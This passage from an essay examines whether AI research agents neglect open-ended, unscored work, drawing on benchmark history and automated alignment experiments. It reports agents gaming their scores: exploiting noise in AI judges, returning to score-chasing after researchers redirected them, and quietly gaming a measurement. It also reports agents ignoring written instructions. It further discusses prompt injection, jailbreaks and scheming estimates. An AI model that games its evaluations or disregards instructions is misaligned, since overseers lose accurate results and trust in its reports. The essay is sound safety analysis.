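If agents can't yet do open-ended research, a company that knows this can give the work to people. The research will be neglected if the company gives it to agents anyway, or stops funding it because the agents' results look poor compared with their results on scored tasks.

InnovationEval is mostly evidence that the agents lacked ability. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also failed to match its result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. These agents had the right idea available but couldn't fully carry it out. This is only one task, though, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

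The case studies are harder to interpret. The agents had sound hypotheses, enough money and the skill to run hundreds of experiments. They acknowledged instructions to explore for a minimum time, then ignored them, so simply telling agents to be more ambitious is unlikely to be enough. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick to an early view. More reasoning did help, since trial runs without it produced worse papers.

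The image-classifier runs are closer to neglect. The models had thought of the better idea, and another run showed that a model could make it work, but adjusting the schedule brought quicker gains. A developer could change the outcome by reserving some attempts for ideas that depart from the current best program. The Amazon agent's silence about its metric could be either. Developers could find out with little effort by asking the agent after each run for the strongest reason to think the metric is wrong, and having an engineer read the answers.

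The distinction may matter less over time if agents keep improving fastest on scored tasks. A manager who has seen *TasteVal*'s results has good reason to give agents more scored problems. For open-ended questions, there are only two graded papers and no trend.

### Slow and costly experiments

Slow experiments are at a disadvantage in a scored loop even when they end in a clear number. Suppose a pipeline has 100 GPU-hours and looks for the single best result, as in the formula from Choi and colleagues. Quick experiments take one hour and slow ones take 20, and both produce results with the same average and spread. The best of 100 quick experiments will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five slow ones only about 1.2. The slow experiments would need more than twice the spread to match the quick ones. Hill-climbing adds to the disadvantage, because the pipeline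 can learn from 100 quick results but only five slow ones.

So far, people have set most of the limits that keep slow experiments out. An autoresearch run lasts five minutes. *FML-bench* admitted only tasks whose validation runs finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, to keep the benchmark affordable. *TasteVal* required that an expert could make good progress within 40 GPU-hours. These limits are reasonable for a test, but they leave developers with little evidence about how agents handle slower experiments.

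The agents themselves don't seem to avoid expensive experiments. At Amazon they ignored cost, treating a 15-hour run on several GPUs like a 30-minute check. A loop can also handle fairly slow experiments if they end in a score. The book-prediction system took nine to 19 hours per attempt, and its agents still made large gains in about 60 attempts. OpenRSI, an open research community, has published a preview of a benchmark with runs of roughly 6,000 to 21,000 GPU-hours each, again with fixed verifiers. With enough money, a loop can therefore include costly experiments if they are scored.

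A larger budget helps unscored work less. The agents in the case studies had enough compute for bigger experiments but mostly ran small ones, and those in InnovationEval used part of 3,000 GPU-hours on repeats. The large experiment that a pipeline most needs is often a check on the results of its own small ones. Chandran and colleagues retested the designs from early runs of the grouping system on a much larger set of books before building on them. An agent that had to maximise the score would have had little reason to propose this retest, since it could only confirm a gain or remove it.

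Some experiments require waiting, however many GPUs a company owns. The company with the sycophantic chatbot might want to know whether the best of its new versions still stands by correct answers after six months of further updates. This test needs very little computing, so it could run alongside the main loop. But somebody has to keep the old version, remember the question and compare the results. At Amazon, an agent retried a training length that had already failed at least six times, although its written instructions told it not to. A company that wants the six-month answer would therefore do better to put a person in charge of the test.

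## How benchmarks and citations have steered human machine-learning research

An experiment can influence research after the project ends, because once a benchmark gain is published, other researchers cite it and treat it as the baseline their own methods have to beat. Suppose the hypothetical company publishes its 1,000 sycophancy questions along with its best chatbot's score. Another laboratory can try a new training method on the same questions within a week, and reviewers can easily see whether it did better. A researcher who takes up proposal 141, which asks why chatbots give in to users, has no earlier score to beat and must persuade reviewers by argument.

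People have used benchmarks and citations to guide much of machine-learning research since the late 1980s, so there is a long record of how these measures affect the choice of topics.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Researchers tend to test their methods on datasets that others already know. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with records from Papers with Code, the website that later supplied training data for the filter that forecasts benchmark results. They counted how often 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, used each of 2,063 datasets. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

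G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that value if one dataset accounted for 70% of uses and the other three for 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the four-dataset example, this would be a moderate increase in the leading dataset's share, from about 62% to 70%. The trend was weaker in language processing than in the rest of the field.

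Researchers created many of the popular datasets for other tasks. In half of all computer-vision tasks, researchers took at least 71.9% of their datasets from a different task, and only 7.49% of image-generation papers tested their methods on a dataset developed for image generation. Researchers did create datasets for their own tasks, but other people used those less. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses, so a few organisations set the targets for much of the field. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which the people who build AI systems also decide how to evaluate them.

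Two papers can use the same images to study different things, so these figures don't show that the field's questions narrowed. Some concentration is also reasonable, because researchers have to examine a benchmark closely to find out whether it measures anything useful, and few institutions can collect data such as medical records. The analysis left out papers that used no dataset, so it can't show whether conceptual work became a smaller share of research.

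### The methods that faded

For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI and searched 90,000 papers, published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, for keywords of five AI methods. The number of papers on neural networks began to rise steeply in 2013, while output on the other methods stayed flat, including support vector machines (which separate categories by the widest possible margin) and Bayesian models (which represent uncertainty explicitly). Nesta, a British innovation foundation, also found that after 2012 the share of AI papers about deep learning quadrupled while the share using statistical methods halved.

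Total effort on the older methods did not fall, but their share fell sharply because the field was growing so fast. Koch and Peterson attribute part of this fall to benchmarks. If a paper needs record accuracy to count as important, the safest choice for a researcher is to make a small change to the current best method. Companies had a similar reason to keep enlarging their neural networks. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

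Before 2012, papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. If method X reaches 90% accuracy with 1,000 examples and stays there, while method Y reaches 80% with 1,000 and 95% with a million, a learning curve shows that X is better with little data and Y with a lot. A table of the best accuracies, now the usual format, shows only that Y reached the higher accuracy. Methods get no credit in such a table for needing little data or for making decisions people can follow.

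It is harder to say whether the older methods deserved more work. Koch and Peterson think the question of whether a field with one dominant approach produces knowledge better or worse than a more varied one is unanswerable. One argument for continuing to work on old methods is that researchers may need to combine them with new ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with traditional tree search. But a method can also fade because it is worse, and publication counts don't show whether it was worse or just neglected.

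### The hardware lottery and the benchmark lottery

Neural networks were once an unconventional method themselves. Researchers had worked out many of the main ideas by the 1980s, but training was slow on ordinary processors, and building special parallel chips cost too much. Interest had declined by the early 2000s. Then Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors, developed for video games, could speed up training enormously. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, a test of recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000.

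The researcher Sara Hooker argues that whether researchers adopt an idea depends on its merits and also on whether suitable hardware, software and data exist. She calls this element of luck the hardware lottery (summarised in Klinger et al., 2020, *A narrowing of AI research?*). After deep learning succeeded, investors paid for more datasets and computing infrastructure suited to it, which made it even more attractive. A new method that doesn't run well on graphics processors now has to compete with one that has had years of this investment.

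In 2021, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues described a related problem they called the benchmark lottery, in which the method that looks best can depend on which tests researchers happen to use. Suppose method A scores 80, 70 and 60 on three tests, and method B scores 78, 74 and 50. A has the higher average, 70 against about 67, but without the third test B would lead by 76 to 75. An unconventional method is at a disadvantage because other people usually chose the tests before it existed. If it is good at something no standard test measures, its inventor must first convince the field to accept a new test.

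Both lotteries can make a promising method score poorly. An idea filter trained on published scores will treat those low scores as evidence against the method itself.

### Company and university research

Klinger and colleagues also examined whether the range of topics in AI research was narrowing. They started with the 1.84 million articles posted on arXiv by August 2020, identified the ones about AI, and used a statistical model to find topics, which are groups of words that tend to appear together. They discarded vague groups such as "recent previous variety", which left 557 topics.

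They measured diversity in three ways, because no single measure captures it. The first considers how evenly papers are divided among topics. The second adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. A field with one enormous topic and dozens of tiny, unusual ones could do well on the second measure but would do poorly on the first and third.

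Klinger and colleagues concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though the field was growing so fast that 60% of all its papers dated from after 2018. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and more influential. Companies specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses in health.

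One likely reason is that a company that preserves an alternative method pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even though everyone would gain from preserving an alternative. If research agents at leading AI companies adopt the companies' priorities, the agents' work may start out narrower than the field as a whole.

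In the same data, however, topics related to computers and society, including ethics, education and health, became a larger part of AI research, though some of this growth was work on Covid-19. Researchers can evidently give more attention to questions without standard benchmarks even while benchmarks dominate their field's main conferences.

### Citations in very large fields

If agents make papers easy to produce, the volume of publication may itself hinder new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI. They expected new ideas to spread less easily in large fields for two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge each one by its relation to work they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to famous papers. New ideas also compete with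 one another, so none gets enough attention for long enough to catch on.

Citation patterns fit these expectations. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the same list a year later. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

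They also used a measure of disruption, which is positive if later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. Disruptive papers were much rarer in large fields:

| Papers published in the field that year | Papers with positive disruption | Papers among the most disruptive 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

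Longer reference lists tend to lower disruption scores even when new ideas are just as original, because later papers are more likely to cite some of the earlier work too. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that a small field explores until it finds a fruitful set of ideas and then grows because of them, in which case its concentration on those ideas would follow from their success. They found that field size had an effect beyond that of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

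Ideas that are easy to check may still spread quickly in a large field. A blog post about the research, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests that new tools such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR can do so because individual laboratories can confirm for themselves that they work. New theories have a much harder time. If that is right, many more papers from automated pipelines would most hurt work that benchmarks don't score, since a benchmark record can attract attention in a crowded field but a careful conceptual argument needs somebody to read it.

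### What happened when natural scientists adopted AI

Scientists in other fields have used AI for decades. In a 2026 *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples, they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it had used AI. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. On a sample labelled by experts, its F1 score was 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. The method misses any use of AI that isn't evident from the title or abstract.

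Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. AI users who started as junior researchers began leading projects 1.37 years sooner. The differences in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. But the study is observational, and ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been more likely to take up AI.

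To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, found the centre **c** of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

where **p**ᵢ is the vector for paper i. They repeated this 1,000 times for each discipline. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Hao and colleagues describe this as a shrinkage in the volume of topics studied, but the figure compares the spread of two groups of papers and doesn't count topics that disappeared.

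Almost any group of papers that share a method might look narrower on this measure, because their abstracts share vocabulary. For example, papers that use electron microscopes could well have a smaller extent than papers that don't. The measure also depends entirely on the farthest paper in each sample. However, Hao and colleagues found that AI papers also clustered more on entropy, a second measure that doesn't depend entirely on the farthest paper, and that they had a smaller extent in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. These findings make the clustering more credible, but they don't establish that AI caused scientists to abandon other topics.

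The second main finding was that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. If ten papers cite the same work, there are 45 pairs in which one could cite the other. If this happened in nine of those pairs, a 22% fall would leave about seven. Hao and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of "lonely crowds" that gather around popular topics without building on each other's work. Another explanation is that a useful AI tool attracts users from many areas who have no reason to cite each other. The study's data also fit this explanation, since papers that cited a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground on average than those that cited other papers.

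These results provide little direct evidence about research agents. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics, where most work on AI methods appears. The most common tools in their data were older ones, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which scientists used to analyse data on questions they had chosen themselves. The evidence since ChatGPT's release is preliminary.

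Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to how much researchers used AI on it, but the availability of data did seem to matter. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce, will fall behind. A score could draw machine-learning work towards the questions where AI tools succeed, as plentiful data do in biology.

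### The case for benchmarks

The history of AI before benchmarks shows the risk of relying on unscored judgement alone. From the 1950s to the 1980s, DARPA, the defence agency that was the main funder of American AI research, gave large grants with few conditions to a few leading scientists. Rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle the question. According to a history of one programme that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged it partly by the speakers' body language and how much they sweated. Excessive promises led to disappointment, and funding collapsed in the late 1980s.

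DARPA then tried contests. In 1987 it compared two speech-recognition programs on recordings that were new to both. One followed rules that experts had written, and the other was a statistical model that some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part. The contests settled a years-long argument over the two approaches with a crude score, the number of words each program got right.

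In this case a benchmark ended the neglect of an unfashionable method, and ImageNet did the same for neural networks in 2012. A newcomer with a high score doesn't need famous supporters. Koch and colleagues point out that shared datasets also let small laboratories compete without paying to collect their own data. Koch and Peterson criticize the narrowing but conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after it adopted benchmarks, and largely because of them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that benchmarks worked even though practitioners broke the statisticians' rule of keeping test data locked away.

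It is unclear how much of the progress came from benchmarks, because computers also became faster and datasets larger over the same period. In both successes, the methods could already win on the available test. A benchmark like ImageNet would not have helped neural networks in 1995, when the computers needed to train AlexNet didn't exist. A benchmark can also show which method predicts best without explaining anything. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, effectively solved a task on which structural biologists had held regular contests, but Koch and Peterson say that scientists are no closer to understanding how proteins fold. If biologists stopped studying that question because the contest was over, this would be substitution.

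Researchers who prefer tidy theory can neglect messy methods that work, much as a preference for benchmark scores can lead them to neglect questions that have no benchmark. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy, because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, replied that sticking to methods because one can prove things about them is like looking for lost keys under a street light.

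### What research agents inherit

Career risk explains much of human researchers' conservatism. A young researcher who spends two years on an unfashionable method may not find a job afterwards. Agents have no careers, so a manager can assign twenty of them to work on support vector machines for a month and pay only for the computing. But the manager still has to justify the budget, and the company may judge the results by the same benchmarks as everyone else.

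Agents do inherit the literature that those careers produced, which supplies their training data, their seed papers and the records used to train idea filters. Fazelpour and colleagues discuss Messeri and Crockett's concern that AI tools can narrow the range of methods scientists encounter without appearing to restrict anyone's choice. If an agent never proposes a Bayesian model, the person reading its proposals may not notice that one is missing.

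Agents could weaken both the hardware lottery and the benchmark lottery. An unusual method often runs slowly because nobody has written efficient code for it, and agents are already good at making code run faster. They could also test a method on fifty datasets instead of three, so that its reputation depended less on which tests its inventor chose, and revisit methods that failed in the 1990s for lack of computing power. None of this would change the design of the chips. Somebody would also have to ask for this work, because an agent told to beat the current record will usually do better by starting from the method that holds it.

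Automated pipelines could either reduce or increase reliance on benchmark scores and citations. Agents can read far more papers than people can, so they have less need to rely on famous ones. But the human experts who decide which results matter can't read any faster than before. If pipelines multiply the number of papers, these experts may depend more on scores and citations to choose what to read, or on agents that have learned from both.

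People also retire benchmarks. Researchers introduced the image dataset Fashion-MNIST because they thought MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was too easy and overused, and others have questioned whether ImageNet still measures progress. The agent that sorted books at Amazon never questioned its metric. Unless developers assign agents to criticise benchmarks, a pipeline could keep improving a score long after human researchers would have lost interest in it.

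Neural networks survived their unpopular years because a small group of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept working on them. The agents in the two open-ended case studies did not show this persistence. A company that wanted a pipeline to persist with an unpopular method would have to commit the money in advance and accept years of poor scores without knowing whether the method would ever work.

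## Which parts of alignment research agents can do

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme in 2026, agents made rapid progress on alignment problems and beat the human results used for comparison. This is unexpected if pipelines neglect whatever is hard to measure, because Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

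### A weak model teaching a strong one

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work that they can't fully check. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a small version of this, the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. Ideally the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

In the experiment, from April 2026, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

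PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's performance, S is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher's labels, and C is its performance after learning from the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct answers. If it reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. With these invented numbers, the human researchers' PGR of 0.23 would mean the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and the agents' 0.97 would mean it is right 79.4% of the time.

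The conditions favoured the agents. The researchers had only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and check their scores as often as they liked. The agents also worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But some of the agents' successes came in directions the researchers had expected to fail, so more hours of human tuning might not have found them.

The agents needed some help to explore. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or weighting some training examples more than others. Without these, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving them more detailed guidance also hurt their results. They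 did worse with a fixed workflow and much worse with a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

It is less clear how well the methods work outside the original experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 when the models had to check mathematical answers and 0.47 when they had to check code. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. The method that Anthropic tried in its production training had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but in production it added half a point, which was not a clear difference. Anthropic says that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

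### Reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour

A second experiment, in August, covered a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents retrain small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for up to 48 hours while sharing their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

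Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved was

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method might close 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three sycophancy benchmarks. The ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall, so agents have to change something that all the benchmarks pick up.

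A longer version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the results for each failure. The best method closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 79% for prompt injection, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for its goal. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the best method beat the original model on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better in almost all audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to invent scenarios and question another over several turns. Agents that had only learned the quirks of their benchmarks would be unlikely to produce methods that pass all these tests.

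The comparison with human researchers is weaker. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On sycophancy, the best human idea closed 12% of the gap. But the researchers never saw results and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring also puts untested ideas at a disadvantage, because an idea scores zero if it fails on a single benchmark or damages the model's general abilities. Every human idea scored zero for three of the seven failures. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine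 what the agents find.

Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either, as 30 such runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own ideas. On jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Different starting points had helped a great deal in April, but those were vague. The August ones were complete proposals, much like the specific ideas that had held the April agents back.

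In both experiments, a "direction" was a way of solving a problem that people had already chosen. Neither experiment tested whether agents can decide which alignment problem to work on.

### What the scores missed

The results depended heavily on which benchmarks were used to score the agents. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, produced almost no average improvement on tests they hadn't seen. On two of those jailbreak benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods tended to make the model refuse harmless requests as well, and a separate check had to reject these methods.

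Using several benchmarks together worked much better, but a rising score could still be misleading. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking. On prompt injection, where a lower audit score is safer, the original model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. With only four methods for each failure, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the second half of a long rise in benchmark score may add little safety.

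All ten winning methods also made the model worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points on a test of that skill. These drops barely affected the methods' scores, and the check on general abilities was too coarse to reject drops of this size.

Agents working on the same failure mostly converged on one kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. To broaden the search, Chen and colleagues tried a novelty filter that accepted a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. On a 100-point scale, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, in which a model takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. The filtered methods did at least as well on the benchmarks.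 In the audits, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A company can evidently get more unusual methods by asking for them, but it still has to find out which ones generalise.

The way problems are selected also causes omissions. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the original model scored below 0.9 out of 1, so that the agents had room to improve it. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it would exclude a failure that appears in one test out of a thousand, however dangerous it is. They name unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, because the agents need a score to work on and these failures don't provide one. Failures that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days are also difficult to address this way, because nobody can test hundreds of remedies for them in a weekend. They worry that alignment may therefore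 improve more slowly than capability.

In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best dataset, with roughly 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri audits were an independent test in the experiments on smaller models, but not in this one, because the agent was trying to improve its results on them.

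### Dividing up alignment research

These experiments cover a particular part of alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field as follows:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments, for a given idea of what alignment means. The hypothetical company does this when it tests which training method makes its chatbot give way less often.
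- **Conceptual research** improves people's understanding of what they are aiming for, how to get there and how to measure it.
- **Direct alignment work** makes a particular system safer, for instance by checking its training data for examples that reward flattery.

Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although it is usually part of an empirical project and often the hardest part. His reason is that companies will automate the skills for running alignment experiments anyway, since they are largely the same as those for improving capabilities. But they may not automate the skill of choosing a good measure at the same time. He concludes that if experiments become plentiful first, deciding what they should measure becomes more valuable.

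Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. In conceptual research, they can only think about an argument and debate it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would count it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

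Weak-to-strong supervision involves all three kinds of research. Someone first had to argue that a small model teaching a larger one is a fair stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than they are. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran experiments to see whether a strong model could outperform its weak teacher, which Carlsmith lists as normal science. Once performance gap recovered (PGR) existed as a metric, raising it was number-go-up work, and Wen and colleagues gave this part to agents. In August, too, people had already named the ten failures and approved the benchmarks, after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each.

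Proposal 141, which asks whether the company's chatbot loses confidence in its answer or merely defers to the user, would be normal science. So would much interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such work, because experiments on AI models are fast and researchers can look inside the models. Later evidence is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran experiments competently but made no substantial progress on either open-ended question. There is hardly any direct evidence on conceptual research, although models did little better than guessing on *TASTE*, the test of judgement about safety proposals.

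The boundaries aren't sharp, because ordinary experiments also depend on concepts. If two teams report very different rates of sycophancy, somebody may have to notice that they meant different things by the word.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, which does alignment research, described three runs in which teams of four to six Claude agents worked on problems where the score was a less accurate measure of the research goal. The agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A leaderboard ranked submissions by their results on a hidden test.

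In the most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. Safety researchers do this to study such behaviours. The agents reached the top score almost at once, which made the score useless for measuring further progress. They then designed harder tests, improved their methods against those, and reached a result that Arcadia's researchers considered correct and useful. A repeat of the run went much the same way.

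Unlike the case of the Amazon agent, which never questioned its metric, this one shows that agents can replace a bad measure, at least when it no longer gives them any information. They have less reason to replace a score that keeps rising but doesn't measure what it should.

The agents did badly on the most open-ended task, which was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed opinions from Claude. AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had put their effort into exploiting random variation in the judges' scores. The researchers asked them to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a different draft, but each time the agents went back to pursuing the score. In a repeat run, an agent that restarted without its earlier context began gathering data from a forum but stopped when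 it lost first place. The task may have encouraged such behaviour, since the conclusion was fixed in advance and the agents had instructions to maximise the score.

In the remaining run, agents taught a model to associate invented sets of features, and the score rose steadily. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought the run had succeeded. The team discovered that some agents had spent part of their time gaming the measurement only when it questioned them about their goals at points during the run. One organisation picked these three runs as illustrations, so they can't show how common such problems are, but they do show that work can score well and make a good first impression while partly missing its purpose.

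### Tasks on which human judgement is unreliable

Replacing a poor score with human judgement may not be enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a company that uses agents to help establish whether its next model is safe. They assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the research. Their argument has five steps:

1. The company needs a reliable estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.
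2. Producing the estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People must decide what an honesty test reveals about a model's real aims, how to combine evidence that shares assumptions, and which research directions to fund.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers overlook. Some mistakes will also look unlike any that people make, and reviewers will have far more work to check.
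4. In most sciences, later results expose errors. In alignment, a company might discover its error only after it had released a dangerous model.
5. Agents therefore have to perform these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to do so.

An example with invented numbers shows why shared assumptions matter. Suppose ten experiments find no sign of scheming, and each would miss a scheming model half the time. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten would miss the scheming if it is. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 10%, even though no single experiment contains a mistake.

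Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about false confidence, which can also lead to neglect. A company that wrongly believes it has solved a problem will move its researchers elsewhere. And if copies of one model choose research directions, they may all overlook the same one.

The premise that people judge research directions badly has some support. In *TASTE*, two safety researchers who had not yet discussed a pair of proposals agreed barely more often than chance. But this kind of disagreement is mostly noise, which shrinks when more people judge. As an example of systematic error, which most judges share, Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, without evidence for it. Nobody has measured how often alignment researchers share such errors.

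The claim that agents' mistakes are harder to find than people's is largely a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and Wen and colleagues needed much less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But the researcher at Arcadia missed problems in a task he or she knew well. Repeated runs there also tended to settle on the same strategies and fail in the same ways, which supports the worry about correlated mistakes.

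The lack of safe feedback matters most for very capable systems. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. The most direct way to learn how a model behaves in the world is to release it and watch. A company can release a sycophantic chatbot, notice the flattery and retrain the model. But if a system could cause irreversible harm, the company has to rely on indirect tests and experiments with weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the system it wants to release.

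### Can scored work help with the rest?

Carlsmith's reason for optimism is that if agents can do a great deal of empirical research, people can use it to improve how they judge conceptual research. For example, agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find them. The experimenters would know where the mistakes are, so they could score each kind of assistance, even though there is no general way to score philosophy. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that a weak-to-strong supervision method that works across many subjects could help train agents to assess vaguer tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project.

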